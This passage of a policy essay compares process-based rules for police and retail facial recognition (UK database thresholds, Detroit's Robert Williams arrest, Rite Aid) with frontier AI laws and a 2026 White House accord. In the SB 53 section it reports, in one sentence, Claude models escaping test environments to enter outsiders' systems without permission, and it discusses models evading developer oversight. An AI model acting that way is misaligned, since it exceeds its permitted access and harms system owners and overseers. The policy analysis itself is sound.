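Even a threshold of 0.85 is not clearly fair. The laboratory considered the differences in false positives at that threshold too small to assess as statistically significant. But a rate of 0.2 percent is about eight searches, and the percentages imply that most were for Black women. As with the seven false matches in the NeoFace test, there were too few errors to show that the groups faced equal risk.

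The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police were using. However, the Home Office had written that the software, at its operational setting, returned a match in over 99 percent of searches for people in the database. If that figure comes from the laboratory's results, the threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower, since at 0.85 the software found only 97.4 percent. It was presumably above zero, because 44 percent of police searches before the change returned nobody. These inferences rely on rounded figures, but they place the threshold in the range where the laboratory measured large differences between groups.

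More recent figures also suggest that the higher threshold was not restored. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match, according to Candelario (2026), who cites the inspectorate in an article for CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. The share had been 14 percent under the higher threshold.

The laboratory's percentages cannot show how often these searches pointed to the wrong person. If false matches rose in proportion to the size of the database, as Mansfield assumed for NeoFace, a false match rate of 2.7 percent with 180,000 photographs would become nearly three false candidates per search with 19 million. But real searches often returned nobody, perhaps because police photographs tend to score lower than the volunteers' photographs or show a different mix of people. The laboratory warns that scores change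 with image quality and that users may need to adjust the threshold.

The Home Office said the problem affected some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". In the test, those circumstances included searches for people who were not in the database. The police cannot know in advance whether a person is in the database, and the low success rate in Scotland suggests that searches for people who are not in it may be common.

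### Whether people caught the errors

The Home Office's main defence is that the software makes no decisions. In its summary, it says that results are intelligence rather than evidence, and that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine any match and always look for other evidence. It adds that these safeguards predate the laboratory's report, and that police have since reissued the training and guidance.

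This is a reasonable way to use an imperfect search tool, but human review can reduce the number of errors without removing the bias. If reviewers are equally careful with every candidate, the ratio of errors between groups stays the same. Suppose they wrongly accept 2 percent of false candidates, whatever the person's race. At a threshold of 0.8, 10,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would return the wrong person about 990 times, and reviewers would wrongly accept about 20. The same number of searches for White women would return the wrong person about ten times, and reviewers would probably accept none.

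The defence also depends on people following the procedure. The government asked HMICFRS to inspect how police use these searches and, according to Jones, to examine whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes several of the inspectorate's findings.

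Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred photographs and pictures of several faces, which made the results less reliable.

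Candelario reports that police did not always log their use of the software, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. Without that record, a supervisor cannot check whether an officer found other evidence, and a force cannot count its mistakes.

The inspectors' findings contradict the claim that people always applied the safeguards, but words such as "some" and "a small number" do not show how often people failed to apply them. Even a low failure rate could matter, because about 216,000 searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026. A failure in one of every 1,000 would affect more than 200 cases. The inspectorate also examined whether staff followed the rules, not how accurately they compare faces. Measuring accuracy would require giving operators lists of candidates, some without the right person, and counting their mistakes.

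As of November 2025, the police chiefs' documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches. That is weak reassurance if forces do not log every search. The record also leaves out people whom officers questioned or investigated but did not arrest.

Alvi Choudhury's case shows how the checks can fail, whichever database the police searched. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that police arrested him over a crime 100 miles away after a facial recognition error. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but officers still took him into custody. The police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021 after someone attacked him on a night out. They had released him then without further action.

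HMICFRS found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Raising the match threshold makes a false match with one of those photographs less likely, but only deleting the photograph removes the risk to the person in it.

The ICO audited Leicestershire Police's searches of stored images because the force was not using live recognition at the time, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). It also audited Essex Police and found a high level of assurance for such searches, above the "reasonable" level for the force's live recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Essex Police therefore appears to have had good data protection procedures for searching stored images.

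However, the ICO made 107 recommendations across the five forces it audited, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The recommendations dealt with gaps in oversight, training, staff roles and records. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compliance was generally weaker for searches of stored images than for live recognition. Essex showed the opposite pattern, so the strength of the safeguards seems to depend on the force.

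Such audits check how a force manages personal data. They do not measure how often its staff accept a wrong match, so even a high rating does not show that human review works. The ICO also wants forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. That is hard for a single force because the Home Office buys the national system's software and the police chiefs' council has set the threshold for every force.

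### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a replacement for the Cognitec software. The supplier is Idemia, and the algorithm is for a new national facial matching service (Home Office, *Facial recognition technology tests*, 2025). The National Physical Laboratory (2025) evaluated the algorithm for searches of stored images and for checks in which an officer photographs someone with a mobile device. Idemia's search software did well on group differences in NIST's 2019 study, but the Home Office bought a much later product.

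In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the new algorithm early in 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. The inspectorate's report in November 2026 still described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests that the Cognitec software was still in use during at least part of the inspection, which was due to begin by the end of March.

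The Home Office's summary says that police can use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance", while a spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it "has no statistically significant bias", without mentioning settings. The summary is more informative, because the size of the bias can depend on the threshold. The Cognitec software also had a setting with no false positives for any group in the laboratory's test, although it missed more Black people than White people at that setting. The police chiefs had tried a higher threshold and given it up within about a month, so the benefit of the new algorithm will depend on whether forces get enough useful results at a fair setting to keep using it.

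## Detroit and Rite Aid: rules on how a face match is used

British inspectors found that some officers investigated too little before acting on a possible face match. Sworn testimony about a face search, given in a Detroit lawsuit, shows in more detail how that can happen. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop he had last visited in 2014. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reported that the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change how its police use the technology.

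### From a blurred still to an arrest

The thief spent two minutes in a Shinola shop in October 2018 and took five watches. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives Williams's side of the case, says the cameras filmed him from above in poor light while a baseball cap shaded his face. Five months later, a Detroit detective requested a face recognition search using a still from the video. The department had bought face recognition software in 2017 but had no policy on it for the first two years, according to Deadline Detroit's *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down*.

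A more accurate algorithm could have helped only to a limited extent with this picture, because software cannot recover details the camera did not record. A rule against searching with poor pictures would have been a better safeguard. The Michigan State Police, who ran the search for Detroit, had no set standard for probe images. In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Krystal Howard* (2023), the manager of the face recognition unit testified that examiners judged for themselves whether they could see enough of the face to compare it.

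The state's database held around 50 million photographs, including current and expired driver's licences. Two algorithms searched it, and each returned 243 candidates. The state had not chosen a minimum score, so the lists included even weak candidates. One of the algorithms, made by NEC, was old, and Howard believed the state had not updated it since 2001. The other, from Rank One Computing, was new. A third search, of an FBI database, returned nothing.

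The new algorithm produced the false lead, ranking an expired licence photograph of Williams ninth. He did not appear on the outdated software's list. Better software had its best chance of preventing the arrest at this step. A more accurate algorithm might have ranked the real thief first if his photograph was in the database. If it was not, every candidate was wrong, and greater accuracy would have helped only with a match threshold high enough for the software to return nobody.

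The software had rated eight other photographs as more similar to the thief than Williams's, but an examiner chose his. In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), the examiner listed the similarities that had persuaded her, including the tip of his nose, the thickness of his lips and the pattern of his facial hair. She could not recall how many of the other candidates she had compared in the same way.

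The examiner also did not check whether the licence was current, and no rule required her to. The database held a newer photograph of Williams, which Howard believed had not appeared among the candidates. This was a reason to doubt the match, because if Williams had been the thief, his newer photograph might well have scored highly too. The examiner then sent her choice, without the other candidates, for review by a senior colleague, who agreed. Better software might have given the examiner a different face to consider, but it would not have made this review more thorough.

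The state police sent Detroit police a report naming Williams as an investigative lead, with a warning in bold capitals at the top that the result was not probable cause for an arrest. In their own report, Detroit police wrote only that facial recognition "came back with a hit", according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*.

In July 2019 a second detective arranged a photo lineup of Williams and five other men. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. So the detective showed the lineup to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. According to the ACLU's complaint, police had already told her about the face match, and she compared the six photographs with a still from the video that she had brought.

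A more accurate algorithm would not have made this lineup reliable. The software had suggested Williams because he looked like the man in the still, and the contractor may have noticed the same resemblance. Better software could make such a lineup less reliable when the real culprit is missing from the database, because it would find a more convincing lookalike.

The detective requested an arrest warrant the same day. His request omitted that the contractor had not witnessed the theft and that the still was blurred. A sergeant who worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience approved it, and a magistrate issued the warrant in August. Nobody had asked Williams for an alibi, although the complaint says he was driving home from work at the time of the theft. In September 2019 Detroit restricted face recognition to violent crimes and home invasions, but it did not review existing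 warrants.

Officers arrested Williams the following January in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later. Once the police had the false lead, better software could not have prevented any of their later mistakes.

The police chief at the time called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Tarrant (2023), in *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant*, blamed the department more than the detective, because it had given its detectives no training on face recognition and no adequate policy for using it. Williams's lawyers paid Tarrant, a former assistant police chief, for his opinion, but the events support it, since several people had to approve or accept the lead before the arrest and none of them stopped it.

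### The 2024 settlement

Williams and the city settled in June 2024, without the city admitting liability. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) lets the court enforce the agreement for four years. The agreement's rules address most of what went wrong.

| What happened to Williams | What the settlement requires |
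|---|---|
| Police searched with a blurred still after a shop theft | Police may search only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, and must reject unsuitable pictures |
| The lead came from an expired licence, and nobody looked into his newer photograph | The report must list the dates of any other photographs of the same person in the database, and describe faults in the probe image |
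| A contractor who had seen only the video viewed the lineup | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup, and police must first have independent evidence against the suspect |
| The contractor knew about the face match, and the detective on the case was in the room | An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, and nobody may mention the face match |
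| Police obtained a warrant with a face match and a lineup | Police need further reliable evidence, and two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request |

A second examiner and a supervisor must also approve every lead. This is stricter than the review in Williams's case, but the rules do not require either of them to see the other candidates, so both reviewers could repeat the earlier reviewer's mistake of judging one pair of photographs on its own.

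Detectives who use the technology must learn how a search works, what makes a picture unreliable, and that studies have found lower accuracy for people with darker skin. The department had a year to train detectives already in the job. Any breach of the face recognition policy is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal.

The settlement also required the department's civil rights division to audit, within 180 days, every face recognition lead from February 2017 to August 2023 that preceded an arrest or warrant. For each lead, the division had to record whether police had other evidence. If police had relied only on a face match, or on a match and a lineup, the department had to tell the prosecutor. This could help victims of the same mistake whose cases nobody had yet noticed.

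Almost all of these are process requirements. The settlement does not set a minimum accuracy for the software or require anyone to measure its error rate. The police must give their civilian oversight board weekly figures for searches and leads, but not for how many leads pointed to the wrong person. Virginia's reporting rules also did not require that figure.

The state police had little of this information either. Howard testified that her unit began asking detectives, probably after 2019, whether its leads had been successful, but often received no reply.

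### Compliance since the settlement

Detroit police used face recognition 28 times in 2024, according to Deadline Detroit. The department attributes the fall in use to its stricter policies, BridgeDetroit reports. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a false match. But the settlement was in force for only about half of that year, and the figure does not show whether officers found independent evidence in the 28 cases.

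The audit would be better evidence, but the settlement does not require the department to publish it. The court can order the police to comply if one of the parties files a motion, so enforcement depends largely on Williams's lawyers finding out about a breach. Required disclosures should help them do so. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), police must give the prosecutor the face recognition report in any case that leads to charges, and defence lawyers must be told that police used the technology.

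Detroit's previous rules are a reason for caution. The policy of September 2019 required two levels of review for every lead, and in July 2020 the police chief and his deputy assured the oversight board that it would have prevented Williams's arrest. In February 2023, while that policy was in force, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Hers was the third known allegation of a wrongful arrest in the city after a false match, according to the ACLU of Michigan (2023).

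The 2019 policy focused on checking the match and did not stop detectives from building a lineup around it. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* says such lineups led to every known wrongful arrest from the technology in Detroit. The 2024 rules are more promising because they address this mistake.

### Wrongful arrests across the United States

The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States by January 2025, and others have come to light since. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after software suggested him as a match for a man who had exposed himself to a woman. The New York Times reported that Williams was about eight inches taller than the man she had described. She nevertheless picked him out of a photo lineup, and the police again treated the lineup as confirmation of the match that had put him in it. He spent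 more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The true number is unknown, partly because a defendant may never learn that the police used face recognition. Robert Williams found out when officers questioning him turned over the report with his licence photograph on it. Howard testified that the Michigan State Police did nothing to ensure that defence lawyers heard about searches that had found nobody or had first pointed to someone else. Either result could help a defendant argue that the police had the wrong person.

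Some innocent people may also plead guilty to avoid the risk of a longer sentence, so their cases are recorded as convictions rather than mistakes. Others may go free without anyone investigating why the police suspected them. The known cases come mostly from lawsuits and journalism, so they can't be used to determine how often a false match leads to an arrest or whether this is becoming more common.

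### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

The settlement relies on human reviewers, as do most police policies on face recognition. Experiments suggest that human review is a weak safeguard unless the reviewers are unusually skilled. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), by the psychologist David White and colleagues, tested whether people could find the right person in a list of candidates from a system that screens passport applications, or recognize that the person was not there. Participants were wrong more than half the time with adult faces.

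Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist examiners with extensive training did 20 percentage points better. Practice alone seems to teach people little about comparing strangers' faces, but careful selection and training may help. Training doesn't guarantee a correct match, though, since the examiner who chose Williams had taken face-comparison courses from the FBI and a private company.

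Reviewers may also defer to an earlier decision. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some first saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be a match or not. The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they believed a computer or a person had made the decision.

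The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from different ones as well as before, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match. This is a problem for any review in which the second person already knows the first person's answer, as in Williams's case. A better procedure would give the second examiner the whole list without saying whom the first had chosen. However, the experiment used volunteers rather than police examiners, and the effect may be smaller among specialists.

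### Rite Aid's untested alerts

Shops can harm people with false matches too. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The software compared shoppers with a database of people the company suspected of theft or other trouble, and alerted employees when it found a match.

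The FTC said in its complaint that Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it, or ask its suppliers whether anyone else had. One supplier expressly declined in its contract to promise that the product was accurate. Employees added tens of thousands of pictures to the database, many of them of poor quality. Once the system was running, Rite Aid did not track how many alerts were wrong.

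In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in the database, from over 130 stores in cities as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. Nearly all of these alerts must have been false, and a simple count would have revealed the problem.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid employees acting on false alerts followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case, it said, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. It also alleged that the company used the technology disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group, and that false alerts were more likely in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to settle.

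The resulting order banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance. It also required the company to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. To use such a system after the ban, Rite Aid would first have to set up a programme to assess the risks, train its staff, notify the people affected and investigate their complaints.

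Under the programme, the company also had to test the system before using it and at least once a year afterwards. The tests had to reproduce conditions in the stores, measure how often the system was wrong and check whether error rates differed between groups, such as by race or sex. If the company could not control the risk of serious harm, it had to stop using the system.

Under this order, testing is a process requirement. Virginia's law set a minimum score for suppliers' software, while the FTC required Rite Aid to measure its own error rate and act on the result, without setting a maximum. The advantage is that the test would reflect the company's own cameras, database and customers, but the company would decide, at least at first, how many errors were too many. Two retailers with the same error rate could reach opposite decisions, and each could argue that it had followed the order.

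The programme will probably never be tested in practice at Rite Aid. The company was already bankrupt when it settled, and it closed its last stores in 2025.

### Can process rules be enforced?

A common objection to process rules is that people ignore them. Detroit is good evidence for this, since detectives there disregarded a warning in bold capitals. According to the ACLU's complaint, officers could confirm they had read a new policy by ticking a box on a computer. Detroit's face recognition unit adopted rules on picture quality and second reviews in April 2019, but detectives outside the unit did not have to know them.

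The settlement's supporters can reply that its rules are harder to ignore than a warning. A detective must get named approvals before an arrest, attach the face recognition report to any warrant request and list the other evidence on a form. An auditor can check each of these steps years later, and a judge can enforce them. But a signature, like the supervisor's on Williams's warrant request, does not show that anyone considered the evidence carefully.

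Process rules can also be relaxed or expire. Detroit cannot weaken the main protections for four years, but from the summer of 2028 its police could ask the oversight board to relax them. Virginia's rules on police conduct lasted only four years. Performance standards are no more durable, since Virginia's 98 percent floor expired on the same day. How long either kind of rule lasts depends on who has the power to change it.

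The stronger objection is that a procedure can do no good even when people follow it perfectly. Detroit's records should show whether a second examiner approved each lead, but not whether second examiners catch mistakes.

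## What frontier AI laws require in Europe and the United States

Laws on frontier AI also rely mostly on procedures and largely let each developer decide how safe a model must be. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows the closest comparison with facial recognition because it regulates both technologies.

### Facial recognition under the EU AI Act

The act bans a few uses of AI. Developers may not build face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Other systems that identify people at a distance, including those that search stored photographs, count as "high-risk", and their developers have many duties. One-to-one verification does not count as high-risk.

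The act's main requirement on results is that a high-risk system achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the developer must state in the instructions for use. The act gives no figure. Virginia set a 98 percent standard for one kind of error and ignored the other, whereas the EU leaves developers, standards bodies and assessors to decide what is appropriate for each use. That could produce a better rule than Virginia's, with limits on both kinds of error. But until someone sets those limits, a vendor can argue that whatever accuracy it achieves is appropriate.

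Most of the other duties are process requirements. The developer must run a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incidents. The act also requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for as long as the system exists (Coglianese and Crum, *Leashes, not guardrails*, 2025). Coglianese and Crum regard the act's rule on the "statistical properties" of training data as more prescriptive. It is still a rule about how people build a system, since representative data do not guarantee equal error rates.

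Users of high-risk systems also have duties. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. In Robert Williams's case the reviews were not separate, because the second reviewer already knew whom the first had chosen. But EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities, whose mistakes can lead to an arrest, from this rule.

Before selling a facial recognition system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the act's requirements. The developer may do this assessment itself if the EU has recognised technical standards for such systems and the developer follows them in full. Otherwise, an outside body examines the developer's quality management system and technical documents. For police systems, that body is a public authority, usually the national data protection regulator.

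The outside body can run its own tests. If all other evidence is not enough, it can also demand access to the trained model, including its parameters, the numbers set during training. NIST's testers never had such access. But the act does not require the model to compute its results in any particular way, so an assessor who examined the model's internals would still be judging accuracy, robustness and similar properties.

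A developer that substantially modifies its system must have it assessed again. This rule handles automatic updates better than Virginia's yearly assessments do, although its effect will depend largely on which updates count as substantial.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement. For systems built into other products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association.

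The amendments also give some developers a clearer legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That may prevent a problem like the one in South Wales, where the police's system had deleted the data needed to check for bias.

### Frontier models under the EU AI Act

The act has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly what this field calls frontier AI. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Most of the EU's rules for facial recognition, the older technology, do not apply yet.

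A developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft.

None of these duties specifies a result that a model must achieve. The act requires developers to test a frontier model, but it sets no requirement for the model equivalent to "an appropriate level of accuracy". It also does not require an outside body to approve the model before release. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers and can investigate them.

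The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires a developer to write a safety framework, which is its plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, and to apply it to each model. The developer identifies the risks and must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It then analyses each risk, decides whether it is acceptable and sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.

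Model evaluations are central to the analysis, and the code requires them to be scientifically rigorous, with results that others could reproduce and that hold outside the test. Evaluators must also try to bring out everything the model can do, with as much skill and effort as a likely attacker would use, because a weaker test could make a dangerous model look harmless. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

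To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer must normally define measurable tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do. An invented framework for cyberattacks might have three:

| Tier | What the model can do | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain known security flaws | Releases the model |
| 2 | Find new flaws in small programs | Releases it with extra safeguards |
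| 3 | Break into a well-defended network unaided | Does not release it |

The developer must allow a safety margin, since a test may underestimate the model or the model may improve after release. If the risk is unacceptable even with safeguards, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until the risk has fallen. The code therefore requires a pass mark for every risk but lets each developer set its own. If a model can find new flaws, another company could still assign it to its bottom tier and release it without extra safeguards.

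The AI Office can challenge that choice. Under the act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, ask for access to it, and require the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a lax threshold could therefore follow its own framework and still face a penalty. In practice, the system's strictness depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and the will to question a developer's judgement.

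### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million.

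A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

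The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models, incident response, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The developer must describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify risky capabilities. The law does not set these thresholds or specify what must happen when a model crosses one. The developer must also describe its own safeguards and how it reviews them before deciding to release a model.

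None of these duties sets a minimum result, but the law makes the developer's own promises enforceable, where such frameworks had previously been voluntary. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

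The developer can also change its promises, and the law does not require anyone to approve the change. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the reason. Under this rule's wording alone, a company could raise a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and publish its explanation weeks later. It would still have to summarise its risk assessments when it released the model, so an attentive reader might notice the new threshold.

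Those summaries are part of a transparency report, which a large developer must publish by the time it releases each new model. The report must give the results of the risk assessments and the extent, if any, to which outside evaluators took part. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Its supporters removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

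The remaining reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone could die or be seriously hurt. These reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year.

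The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to defeat monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In 2026 Anthropic chose to disclose four cases in which its Claude models had got into outsiders' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If nobody was hurt and the models did not deceive Anthropic, such cases appear to fall outside the duty to report.

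New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027 and largely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days in SB 53, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was a requirement on the outcome, though a vague one, and the governor's amendments removed it.

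### The White House accord of September 2026

The federal government has no comparable statute, but on 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. It describes four layers of control, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

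- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
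- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

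These minimum standards apply to a company's controls and do not set a minimum level of safety. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. One company might monitor every conversation its model has about viruses while another monitors one in 100, and both could say they had a minimum standard. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, so the differences may narrow.

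The auditor's job is also unclear. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House said the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The accord gives the auditor the narrower job of checking whether the controls work as intended. A control can work as intended and still have its threshold set too high, as the search thresholds on the UK Police National Database show. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

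The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". However, the accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

California law could already make parts of the accord binding. If a large developer writes the accord's four layers into the framework it publishes under SB 53, it must follow them, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. A company that wants to keep its commitments voluntary therefore has a reason to leave the layers out of its framework.

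### Results, process and mechanism in each law

| Duty | Kind of requirement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: facial recognition must be "appropriately" accurate | Result, with no figure | The developer or an outside body |
| AI Act: quality management, risk management and data rules for facial recognition | Process | The developer or an outside body |
| AI Act: two people confirm a face match | Process | National regulators |
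| AI Act: evaluate frontier models and reduce systemic risks | Process | The AI Office |
| Code of Practice: release a model only if its risks are acceptable | Process, with a result that the developer defines | The developer, usually outside evaluators, and the AI Office |
| SB 53: publish a safety framework and follow it | Process | California's attorney general |
| SB 53: report serious incidents | Process | California's Office of Emergency Services |
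| RAISE Act: report incidents within 72 hours | Process | An office in New York's financial regulator |
| White House accord: monitor models and fix problems | Process | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee |

No row contains a mechanism requirement. The frontier rules use fixed numbers, such as 10^26 operations, 72 hours and $1 million, to define which developers they cover, how quickly those developers must report and how much they can be fined. None of these numbers sets a level of performance for a model. Virginia's law, by contrast, set a number for the software's performance but contained rather little about how the state should check it.

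### Coglianese and Crum's case for management-based rules

Legal scholar Coglianese, whose work with Lazer set out when each kind of rule suits a problem, and computer scientist Crum think legislators are right to favour process. They compare a fixed rule to a guardrail, which keeps cars on a road whose route the builders know in advance. They argue that AI has no such route, so regulation should work more like a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person holds the other end.

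Their argument depends on how much AI systems vary. Regulators write rules by generalising, which works when products are similar and cause similar problems for reasons that people understand. AI systems differ in their design, their training data and above all their uses. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical information and plan a holiday, and its developer may change it every few months. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued more than 1,000 risks associated with AI. A regulator that tried to set a limit for each risk would need to know more than the developers do, and its limits would be out of date before it finished setting them.

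Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they are meant to address. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a law that bans developers from using data on race. A model could still discriminate by learning from postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban might prevent the developer from checking for this.

Under a management-based rule, the developer would instead have to document what its system is for, search for ways it could fail or do harm, test it, act on the results and repeat the process. The regulator could require particular practices, such as adversarial testing, and could send in auditors. Coglianese and Crum illustrate this with the self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. A regulator or auditor who reviewed the company's plan beforehand might have told the company to test more at night, even if no legislator had foreseen the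 problem and written a rule about it.

They accept some performance tests. A car's braking system, they write, should pass the usual braking test whether or not it contains AI, because its task is narrow and well defined. Checking whether two photographs show the same face is also a narrow task, so their argument would allow accuracy limits on face matchers. They think such tests are harder to apply to general-purpose models because these models have many different uses. They would still accept a few specific rules for those models, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis hotline details to someone who asks how to harm themselves.

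This is a good argument against certifying a frontier model with one score, but a weaker one against limits on a few severe risks. Frontier laws mainly cover a short list of risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and a regulator could set a limit for each without anticipating every other use of the model. The regulator would still need a good enough way to measure those risks, and the variety of a model's uses does not by itself determine whether one exists.

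### How a developer can follow its plan and release a dangerous model

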